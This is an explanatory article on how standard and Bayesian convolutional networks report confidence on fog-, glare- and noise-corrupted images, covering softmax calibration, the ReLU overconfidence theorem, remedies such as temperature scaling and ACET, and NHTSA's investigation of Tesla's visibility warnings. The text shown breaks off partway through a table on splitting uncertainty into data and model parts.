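# Confidence of standard and Bayesian convolutional networks on corrupted sensor data

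## What corrupted sensor data does to an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "empty road". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which engineers use in cars, drones and warehouse robots, partly because they work well wherever an object appears in the frame. Such a network can have many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train the network by running it on a large collection of labelled images and gradually adjusting the weights so that the right label gets a higher score.

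Cameras in the field often produce worse images than those in the training set. Low sun washes out part of the frame, fog flattens contrast, and an ageing sensor develops dead pixels. A standard network, which has a single fixed value for each weight, gives the same form of output for these images as for clean ones, sometimes with a high probability. A Bayesian convolutional network averages the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights and measures how much they disagree. A machine can then slow down, stop or call for help when the disagreement is strong. Engineers have to test whether the disagreement actually rises when the image is bad.

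### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. In the simpler case of a grey image, a 3-by-3 filter might have the weights −1, 0, 1 in every row. Over a patch with dark pixels of value 10 on the left and bright pixels of value 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. Over a patch of uniform brightness, the sum is zero. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges, and it detects them anywhere in the image because the network applies the same nine weights at every position.

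Fog might raise the dark side of that edge to 110 and lower the bright side to 140, which cuts the response from 570 to 90. If glare drives both sides to the sensor's maximum of 255, the response is zero, and no later processing of that frame can recover the edge. A dead pixel can produce a response where there is no edge. In an even grey patch of value 100, a single zero in the left column produces a response of 100, slightly more than the real edge produced in fog.

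Later layers apply further filters to the outputs of earlier ones. Between them sit simple steps that set negative values to zero or shrink the grid. Early layers tend to respond to edges and deeper ones to textures, wheels or limbs, so an error in the first layer travels upwards. By the end the network has reduced the image to a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and the last layer computes one weighted sum of that list for each class. This sum is the class's logit, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the logits z of all K classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

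p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the logits are 5 for "vehicle", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "empty road". Softmax converts them to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The network predicts "vehicle", and its confidence is 93.6%, the probability of the top-ranked class.

It is easy to read more into that number than the formula supports. Softmax uses only the gaps between logits, so scores of −5, −8 and −9 also give exactly 93.6%, although every one of them is far lower than before. The probabilities must add up to one, so the network cannot return "none of these" unless the engineers have built in a class for it. And the result is sensitive to scale: double the first set of logits, to 10, 4 and 2, and confidence climbs to 99.7% with the ranking unchanged. Damage to an image that happens to widen the gaps will therefore raise confidence, whatever it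 does to accuracy. (Why the gaps so often stay wide on unfamiliar images has to do with how training shapes the network.)

### When a confidence of 90% means 90%

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of about 90%, roughly 900 of them should be correct. Calibration can only be measured over a set of images, and the result depends heavily on which images are in the set.

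In an invented example, a network is right on 95% of clear frames, with an average confidence of 95%. In fog it is right on 60% of frames, with an average confidence of 90%. If fog makes up 2% of all driving, overall accuracy is 94.3% and overall confidence is 94.9%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points in fog but only 0.6 points over all driving, so anyone who judges the system by one calibration figure over ordinary driving will miss its overconfidence in fog.

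A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 70% of frames show an empty road, a program that labels every image "empty road" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never detects a pedestrian. A useful classifier must also be accurate, and its confidence must be lower on images it is more likely to misclassify.

### Damaged pictures and unknown objects

A corruption is damage to an input that leaves its true label unchanged. A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, so an engineer can measure how often the network classifies foggy images correctly. An object outside the network's known classes is a different problem, because no answer is correct. If a network with only the three classes above is shown a mattress on a motorway, it will misclassify the mattress even in a sharp image, and the best outcome is that it does so with low confidence.

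Researchers call an input unlike anything in the training data out-of-distribution, and the mattress is a typical example. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use, so it covers both the mattress and the fog. Whether a foggy image is also out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Light fog is not out-of-distribution if the training set includes thousands of foggy scenes, but it is if all the images were collected on clear days in California.

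The right level of confidence on a corrupted image falls gradually as the damage gets worse. A pedestrian is easy to make out in thin mist, but in dense fog the frame may be uniform grey, with no evidence that a person is there. No classifier could do better than guess from that frame, so high confidence would be wrong even if the guess happened to be right. This is one reason to keep tests on corrupted images separate from tests on unknown objects. Another is that a method may do well on one and badly on the other.

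### Staying accurate, and noticing when accuracy has gone

"Handling fog" can mean that a network still detects pedestrians, or that it raises an alarm when it probably can't. These goals need different work. Adding foggy images to the training set or fitting a better sensor can improve accuracy, but the network may be just as confident as before in its remaining errors.

Suppose two networks classify the same foggy frames. The first is right on 80% of them, with an average confidence of 94%, and the second is right on 60%, with an average confidence of 61%. The first is the better classifier, but the second may be the safer component for a slow delivery robot that can stop without much harm, because the network's confidence falls when its accuracy does. The choice is harder on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous. The averages also don't show how confidence varies between frames.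 If the second network gives 61% to every foggy frame, its confidence indicates bad conditions but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A car's software has to locate objects, track them and estimate their distance, as well as label whole images. Many object detectors discard any candidate whose score falls below a cutoff. If fog lowers a vehicle's score below that cutoff, the detector outputs nothing, just as it would for an empty road. The car therefore needs another way to detect poor visibility, which could be the spread of predictions in a Bayesian network, a separate classifier for fog and glare, or a check on the sensor itself.

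### The investigation of Tesla's warning system

A US government investigation shows what happens when such a warning comes late or not at all. On 17 October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened case PE24031 on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. When Tesla started to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

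NHTSA closed this first stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes that together killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

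Tesla began work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak claim, and Tesla did not make even that claim about the other six. In April 2025 the company also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If it works, it would serve the other goal of keeping the picture usable, which would leave less to warn about.

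NHTSA believes the count of nine could be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. The crash reports also leave out cases where a warning worked, so nobody can calculate from them how often the system detects fog or glare correctly.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening document, it extended its concern to the warning system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and said it would analyse six more recent incidents. The agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives 18 months as the typical limit for this stage, which would run to September 2027.

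NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, is the latest public official step. It gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the regulator's 24 questions, including the one about the confidence value that triggers an alert. No closure or recall had been reported by early December 2026.

The published files do not show how Tesla's system computes confidence, or whether its alerts depend on anything like a softmax probability. Much of the technical material is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers its first response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records another response that has no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight incidents, which the company says would reveal details of its software. The case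 therefore provides no evidence for or against Bayesian methods. It is useful to engineers for the regulator's questions, which come close to a specification for a warning system of any design.

NHTSA puts those questions to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. It limits "reduced visibility conditions" to those the vehicle cannot clear itself, which excludes rain the wipers can handle. On accuracy, NHTSA asks at what distance the system can still classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. On whether the system notices reduced visibility, it asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, what the cutoff for a trigger is, and how often the trigger produced true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

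The regulator asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. At 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 60 metres before braking. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about another 64 metres, so the car needs about 124 metres to stop. If fog hides a stopped car until it is 80 metres away, a warning issued only when the car appears comes too late. The system therefore has to alert the driver when the view degrades, before there is any object to misclassify.

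The letter also covers the problems caused by an alert that triggers too easily. NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. According to the letter, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they needed to intervene.

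## Why a standard network stays confident on unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if an input moves far enough from the training data, in almost any direction, a standard network gives some class a probability arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof covers most classic convolutional networks, but it applies to inputs that can grow without limit, and camera images can't. Confidence in fog or glare has other causes as well, and researchers still disagree about some of them.

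### A network made of flat pieces

Engineers call the step that sets negative values to zero a ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". For any given image, each ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. Hold that pattern of "on" and "off" units fixed, and all that remains is multiplying by weights and adding constants. The whole network then collapses into one formula for its logits:

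z(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the list of pixel values, V is a table of numbers with one row per class, and a is a list with one constant per class. This function is affine, so each logit changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line.

Another image may switch on different units and so have a different V and a. But a network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns of active units, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own affine formula. The borders are flat because a unit switches on or off where an affine expression crosses zero. Each region is therefore convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convolution, pooling and skip connections preserve this structure.

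A toy network with one input x and two classes shows how confidence can be high far from the training data. Its logit for the first class minus its logit for the second is max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 3). When x is below 0, this difference is zero and each class gets 50%. From 0 to 3 the difference rises, and confidence in the first class peaks at 95%. Beyond 3 the difference falls by one for each unit of x, so the network is back at 50% when x is 6 and is 98% confident in the second class when x is 10. If all the training data lay between 0 and 3, they would provide no evidence for that last prediction.

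### Why confidence tends to 100%

Multiplying every pixel value of an image x by a number α that grows from 1 upwards gives inputs αx along a ray pointing away from the origin. Each region is convex, so if the ray is in a region at α = 3 and again at α = 7, it is in that region everywhere in between. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

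In the last region a single V and a apply. Write v_k for the row of V that belongs to class k. The gap between the logits of classes k and j is then

z_k(αx) − z_j(αx) = α (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

Let k be the class with the largest value of v_k·x. The factor that multiplies α is positive for every other class j, so the constants soon cease to matter and the gap grows without limit. In terms of these gaps, the softmax formula reads

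p(class k) = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−gap between k and j)], summed over all other classes j

As the gaps grow, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1. This happens whether or not class k is correct, and even when the input has no correct class.

The word "almost" allows for two exceptions. Two classes with different rows can tie for the largest value, but only in a vanishingly small set of directions. If two rows are identical, the argument can fail in that region, as it does below zero in the toy network. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network, and they leave open how to enforce them during training.

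For two classes whose logits differ by 0.4α, where α is the scale of the input, confidence is about 60% at α = 1, 88% at α = 5 and 99.97% at α = 20. Confidence rises even though the input keeps the same pattern of light and dark and only its strength changes.

### Temperature scaling only delays the rise

One obvious fix is to shrink the logits. Temperature scaling does this by dividing every logit by a number T before softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a held-out set of labelled images. With T = 2, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and confidence drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy does not change, because the classes keep the same ranking. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that temperature scaling was surprisingly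 effective at correcting this on most datasets.

On the ray, a temperature of T = 2 halves the logit gap to 0.2 times the scale. Confidence is then 98.2% at scale 20 and 99.97% at scale 40. With a larger T, confidence reaches these levels at larger scales, but no fixed T stops it from approaching 100%. Rejecting answers below a fixed confidence cutoff also fails, because confidence exceeds any cutoff below 100% once the scale is large enough.

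Temperature scaling can also fail on inputs much closer to the training data. Engineers normally fit the temperature T on familiar images. The network in the earlier fog example was already well calibrated on clear frames, so the best T for those frames is close to 1, and scaling would leave the network about as overconfident in fog as before.

The rise to 100% is not a fault of softmax as such. A radial basis function (RBF) network also ends in softmax, but it computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples x_l:

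z_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²), summed over all training examples l

Each term is close to zero far from every training example, so the logits are too, and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues showed that every probability is within ε of 1/K once r² is at least (1/γ) log[A / log(1 + Kε)], where r is the distance to the nearest training example and A is the largest total difference between the coefficients c of any two classes. With γ = 1, A = 10 and three classes, a distance of 2.42 brings every probability to within one percentage point of a third. They described finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

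### The experiments of 2018

Hein and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on four collections of small images, including CIFAR-10, a standard set of animals and vehicles in ten classes. On test images from the same set, the CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 94.9% and was right 91.1% of the time. Its mean confidence was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which contain none of the ten classes, and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. Its confidence would have been 10% if it had given every class equal probability.

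One test of the theorem multiplied uniform noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, so "far away" may be quite near or fairly distant.

Multiplied noise is no longer a valid image, because many values exceed the maximum brightness. Even with the values clipped to the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise end up at the maximum, much as they do in an overexposed frame. Keeping pixel values within the valid range therefore does not eliminate the overconfidence. The test used saturated noise rather than street scenes in low sun, so it is weak evidence of how often glare would fool a car's network.

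The networks were small and are now eight years old, so their confidence figures are not an estimate for a system built today.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Changing the training might fix the problem if post-processing can't. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the highest log probability that the network assigned to any class for those images. The penalty is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. They called this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

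Their stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), starts from a noise image and searches its neighbourhood for the variant with the highest confidence. The search may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the network's confidence on that worst case. The mean confidence of the three CIFAR-10 networks came out as follows:

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
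|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Objects from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Neither CEDA nor ACET reduced accuracy. CEDA worked on noise but failed on inputs very close to it, where ACET succeeded. Both helped considerably on images of house numbers. Neither helped on the photographs that most resemble the training set, which are closer than random noise to what a vehicle meets on the road.

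The theorem still holds for the ACET networks. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 45.3 instead of 8.1. Among the images cut back to the valid range, the share with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. That comparison is slightly unfair because each network's noise was scaled by its own factor. But on CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 with both kinds of training, and the share still fell from 99.8% to zero. The house-number network did less well, with more than 95% confidence on 50.2% of the images.

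### An extra class for everything else

Another remedy is to add a "none of these" class and train it on unrelated images. In a simple version, the logit of this class is affine like the others, so any class can still have the highest logit on inputs far from the training data.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the formula for that one logit. Call g(x) the list of features that enters the last layer. An ordinary class has the logit w·g(x) + b. Their extra class squares each feature first and allows only positive weights:

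z_none(x) = w·g(x)² + b

The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features, while the extra logit grows with their square. Suppose the leading ordinary logit is 0.4 times the scale and the extra logit is 0.01 times the scale squared. The ordinary class then leads by 8 to 4 at scale 20, the two are equal at 16 at scale 40, and the extra class leads by 100 to 40 at scale 100. The guarantee therefore applies only to the distant part of the ray, and the network's behavior on the nearer part depends on training.

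Rashid and colleagues set a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. On noise scaled up 10,000 times, a standard CIFAR-10 network accepted every input, while their network, which squares its features, accepted none. A network with a plain "none" class accepted 20% on average over five runs, with a margin of error just as large. On six sets of more realistic images, the standard network accepted 51.1%, theirs 6.0% and the one with the plain "none" class 5.7%. Squaring the features therefore did no better on these images than adding a plain "none" class. The improvement over the standard network came from the extra class and the 300,000 auxiliary images used to train it.

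An extra "none of these" class also carries a risk with corrupted data, because the network may assign a pedestrian in fog to it. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, calibration worsened most for the standard network, followed by the network with a plain "none" class. The squared version did better than both when added to an already trained network. Outlier exposure, which has no extra class and trains the network to give equal probabilities on unrelated images, did best.

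### Networks that the theorem does not cover

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) stresses that the theorem is about ReLU and warns that people often overstate the scope of such results. Many recent networks use smoother functions such as GELU. That change alone is unlikely to make a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs, because these functions behave almost like ReLU when inputs are large (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*).

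Layer normalisation matters more because it limits how large the logits can get. It rescales the numbers inside a layer to a fixed average and spread, separately for each image, so even a very bright input produces numbers of ordinary size. The more common batch normalisation does not limit the logits in this way, because the averages it rescales by stay fixed after training.

Ziomek and colleagues proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks that predict a quantity instead of a class. If the network has even one layer normalisation, anywhere, its expected output after training is bounded for every input. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In their small experiments with real networks, the network without normalisation continued the trend it had at the edge of the data, while the outputs of the normalised networks soon levelled off.

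A ceiling on the logits doesn't make a network cautious, though. A gap of 8 between two classes already means 99.97% confidence. (A Bayesian network can hold the limit below 100% by averaging over its weights.)

### Photographs cannot go to infinity

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Fog also tends to move an image along the ray toward zero, rather than away from it. Many systems subtract the average brightness before the first layer, so zero stands for mid-grey, and fog brings the values closer to it by flattening contrast. If confidence depended only on the scale of the input, fog would lower it.

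But a network's logits also include constants, which don't shrink when the input features weaken. For example, a network's logit for "pedestrian" might be six times the strength of a leg-like feature, while its logit for "empty road" is a constant 3. In clear air the feature has strength 1, and the network predicts "pedestrian" with 95% confidence. When mist halves the feature, each class gets 50%. When dense fog cuts it to 0.1, the logits are 0.6 and 3, and the network predicts "empty road" with 92% confidence. A weak feature may mean that the road is empty or that fog is hiding a pedestrian, and this network can't distinguish the two.

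Objects of unknown classes cause high confidence in a different way, because they can contain strong features of a known class. Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, trained a convolutional network on pedestrians, cars and cyclists from two driving datasets and tested it on objects such as trucks, vans, trees and lampposts. Its mean confidence on these objects was between 97.0% and 99.6%, depending on the dataset and on whether the images came from a camera or a laser scanner. This result is less serious than it sounds, because 94% of the unknown objects in one of the datasets were trams, trucks or vans, and "car" is an understandable answer for a van.

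Their remedy replaces softmax with a layer that compares each logit with its values on the training data. On camera images from the same dataset, this cut mean confidence on unknown objects from 98.3% to 39.7%. The F-score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 95.9 to 95.1.

### Training keeps enlarging the logits

The usual way of training also raises confidence. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which for each labelled image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. With two classes and a logit gap of 2 in favour of the right one, the loss is 0.127. It falls to 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, but never reaches zero. Once the network ranks every training image correctly, making all the weights in its last layer 10% larger lowers the loss on every one of them. The logits can therefore keep growing long after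 the ranking has settled. The larger weights also widen the logit gaps on foggy images, where the ranking may well be wrong.

Engineers can limit this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues list it among the main influences on calibration, along with network depth, width and batch normalisation. The CIFAR-10 network of 2018 already had weight decay, so its 82.5% on noise came from a fairly strong baseline. Engineers can also use label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right class to slightly below 100%. With 5% smoothing and three classes, the target is 96.7%, and the loss is lowest when the gap is about 4.1.

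The direct evidence on the effect of longer training is weaker than the arithmetic. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) trained networks of one family for different lengths of time and found that longer pretraining made them more accurate but worse calibrated. This result fits this account but doesn't show that growing logits are the cause.

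### The case for a drift towards caution

Some researchers doubt that networks typically become overconfident on unfamiliar images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, which is roughly the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, that is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes.

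This was tested on eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images and drawings of familiar objects. The more easily a separate program could tell the new images from the training images, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant.

The team's explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a few of the many directions in which features can vary. Features of unfamiliar images point partly in other directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constants determine most of the output. When the team set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the constant this explanation predicts.

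This conflicts with the theorem less than it seems to, because the input on the ray grows without limit, whereas fog or a change of drawing style keeps the pixels within their range and can make the features smaller. In the 2018 figures, mean confidence did fall, from 94.9% on familiar images to 80.0% on house numbers, but it stayed far above 10%. For calibration, confidence has to fall as far as accuracy does.

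The drift also has exceptions. Predictions moved away from the constant on images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. They also did so when a network that estimates people's ages was given images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, although blur had produced the expected drift. The noise strengthened the features and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network responded to uneven texture as if it were wrinkles, but they aren't sure, and they have no general rule for when the drift will occur.

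The constant prediction that a network drifts towards on unfamiliar inputs may be unsafe. If 70% of the training frames show an empty road, the network drifts towards predicting "empty road" with 70% confidence, even when fog may be hiding someone. Kang and colleagues propose training the network so that its constant is a cautious action. They trained networks to predict the reward for each choice, which was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network that drifts towards its constant will abstain. These networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, and on those inputs they earned higher rewards than a standard classifier, which kept naming classes.

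### Do newer networks have the problem?

The reason a standard network stays confident on unfamiliar inputs depends on its design and training, and the studies have conflicting findings. Most of them report expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families. Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other instead of using convolution, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly than other families' as corruption increased. The amount of pretraining data could not explain the difference, so the team suspected the architecture. Increasing one convolutional network's pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its calibration error after temperature scaling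 at 1.85 percentage points.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite problem, underconfidence, in newer networks. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, correctly classified 86.2% of clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. But it was underconfident, with a calibration error of 9.4 points, against 3.8 for a Vision Transformer. As corruption grew, the newer networks' calibration error fell because their accuracy dropped towards their low confidence. This improvement is welcome, but it doesn't show that the networks recognised corruption such as fog, because their underconfidence was partly offsetting their loss of accuracy.

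Temperature scaling can upset this balance. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 9.4 points to 1.6. But an underconfident network needs a T below 1, which widens the gaps between logits on every image, including the corrupted ones. Under severe corruption, scaling made the calibration of EVA, another recent network, worse than no correction, by 3.4 points at the highest level.

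The newer networks' advantage also did not carry over to medical images. When networks were retrained on four kinds of medical image, the convolutional ones were better calibrated than the transformers on all four. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, calibration error again rose with the error rate, even for the newest designs. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from training, above all from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 result on pretraining data, and they did not vary the possible causes one at a time, so the source of the robustness remains uncertain. Adapting a network to a few thousand warehouse images is probably closer to the medical case than to ImageNet.

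One remedy, the training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But results on artificial corruptions don't always hold elsewhere, so *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 models on real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different country. Methods designed for such shifts were not necessarily better than simple ones. Starting from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images, consistently helped. So did adding a few unrelated images to the set used to fit a correction to the network's confidence, at least for single networks.

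Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. For a delivery robot, that could mean sensible confidence in fog but too little on a clear day, causing it to stop unnecessarily.

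## How a Bayesian convolutional network reports uncertainty

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, but many other settings fit the training images about as well. A Bayesian convolutional network therefore assigns a probability to every setting instead of keeping only one.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let w stand for the complete list of weights and D for the training images with their labels. Before training, the engineer chooses a prior p(w), a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each setting is in advance. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight, which makes small weights more plausible than large ones. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the correct labels, or the product of its probabilities for the individual images. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior,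 the distribution over weights once the data are in:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior add up to one. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a network with millions of weights, so engineers approximate the posterior and draw a limited number of networks from the approximation.

To classify a new image x, Bayesian model averaging takes the prediction of every setting and weights it by the posterior:

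p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose only two settings, A and B, are possible, and each has a prior probability of 50%. For three training images, A gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so its likelihood is 0.648. B gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, so its likelihood is 0.324. The posterior is then two thirds for A and one third for B. If A gives a new image a 90% probability of showing a pedestrian and B gives it 30%, the Bayesian prediction is 70%.

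A MAP (maximum a posteriori) network uses only the most probable setting, here A, so it predicts 90%. Ordinary training with weight decay effectively searches for the MAP network under a Gaussian prior, because the logarithm of that prior is a penalty on squared weights.

### A filter with a distribution

In a Bayesian convolutional network, a 3-by-3 filter has a probability distribution over its nine weights. For each prediction, the program draws one set of nine weights and slides it across the whole image. It does the same for every other filter, then draws new weights and repeats the pass.

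In a Bayesian version of the earlier vertical-edge filter, which has −1, 0 and 1 in every row, each weight varies independently around its old value with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the middle column of pixels is halfway in brightness between the two sides, the response to the clear edge has a mean of 570, as before, and a standard deviation of 39. In fog, the mean falls to 90 but the standard deviation is still 38, so the response varies much more relative to its mean. When glare drives every pixel to 255, the standard filter returns exactly zero. The Bayesian filter's mean response is also zero, but its standard deviation is 76.5, so one draw of the weights may respond as if there were a dark-to-bright edge and another as if there were a bright-to-dark one.

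Real posteriors are rarely this simple. If the training set contains many evenly bright patches, weights whose sum is far from zero will cause mistakes on them. The posterior therefore gives more probability to sets of weights that nearly cancel, and the spread under glare shrinks. Whether glare makes the sampled networks disagree thus depends on the training images.

### Why sampled networks agree on some images and not on others

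Suppose a leg-like shape and a sharp outline both indicate a pedestrian, and the logit gap in favour of "pedestrian" is *a* times the strength of the first feature plus *b* times the strength of the second. In the clear training images, both features have strength 1 whenever a person is present, so the data can determine the sum of *a* and *b*, say 4, but not their separate values. The settings (4, 0), (2, 2), (0, 4) and (−1, 5) all give "pedestrian" a probability of 98% on a clear image of a pedestrian.

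When fog hides the outline but leaves the legs visible, the same four settings give 98%, 88%, 50% and 27%, for an unweighted average of 66%. The MAP network under a Gaussian prior is (2, 2), the setting with the smallest sum of squares, which gives 88%.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) considered a layer that has a separate weight for each pixel. It proved that if a pixel is zero in every training image, and the prior treats its weight as independent of the rest, the posterior for that weight is identical to the prior. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black. The team sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs a lot of computation but comes close to the true posterior, and the weights attached to those corners looked like random noise. In the MAP network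 they were near zero. Noise in a corner therefore changes the output of each sampled network in a different way but barely affects the MAP network. Whether the sampled networks' reaction is a useful warning or simply ruins the prediction depends on the prior. Convolutional filters are likewise unconstrained by the training data for any pattern of pixels that never occurs in a training patch.

Sampled networks do not always disagree on unfamiliar images. The earlier network that predicted an empty road in dense fog compared six times the strength of a leg-like feature with a constant 3. If there are enough clear training images to determine both the 6 and the 3 precisely, every sampled network will have nearly the same two numbers and make the same mistake in fog. Their average prediction will then be as confident as the prediction of any one of them.

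### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The usual measure of how uncertain a prediction is comes from information theory. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, summed over all classes k

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and for two classes it peaks at log 2, or 0.693 nats, when each has 50%.

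The entropy of a Bayesian network's averaged prediction measures total uncertainty. The average of the sampled networks' own entropies measures data uncertainty (also called aleatoric), which comes from ambiguity in the image itself. Subtracting data uncertainty from total uncertainty gives the mutual information between the label and the weights. This is the measure of model uncertainty (also called epistemic), which comes from limited training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as how much uncertainty about the label would disappear if one learned the model's parameters.

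Suppose five sampled networks classify an image hit by glare as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and compare them with five networks that all give the same middling answer:

| | Networks that disagree | Networks that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian probabilities | 0.99, 0.02, 0.97, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.586 from all five |
| Mean probability | 0.586 | 0.586 |
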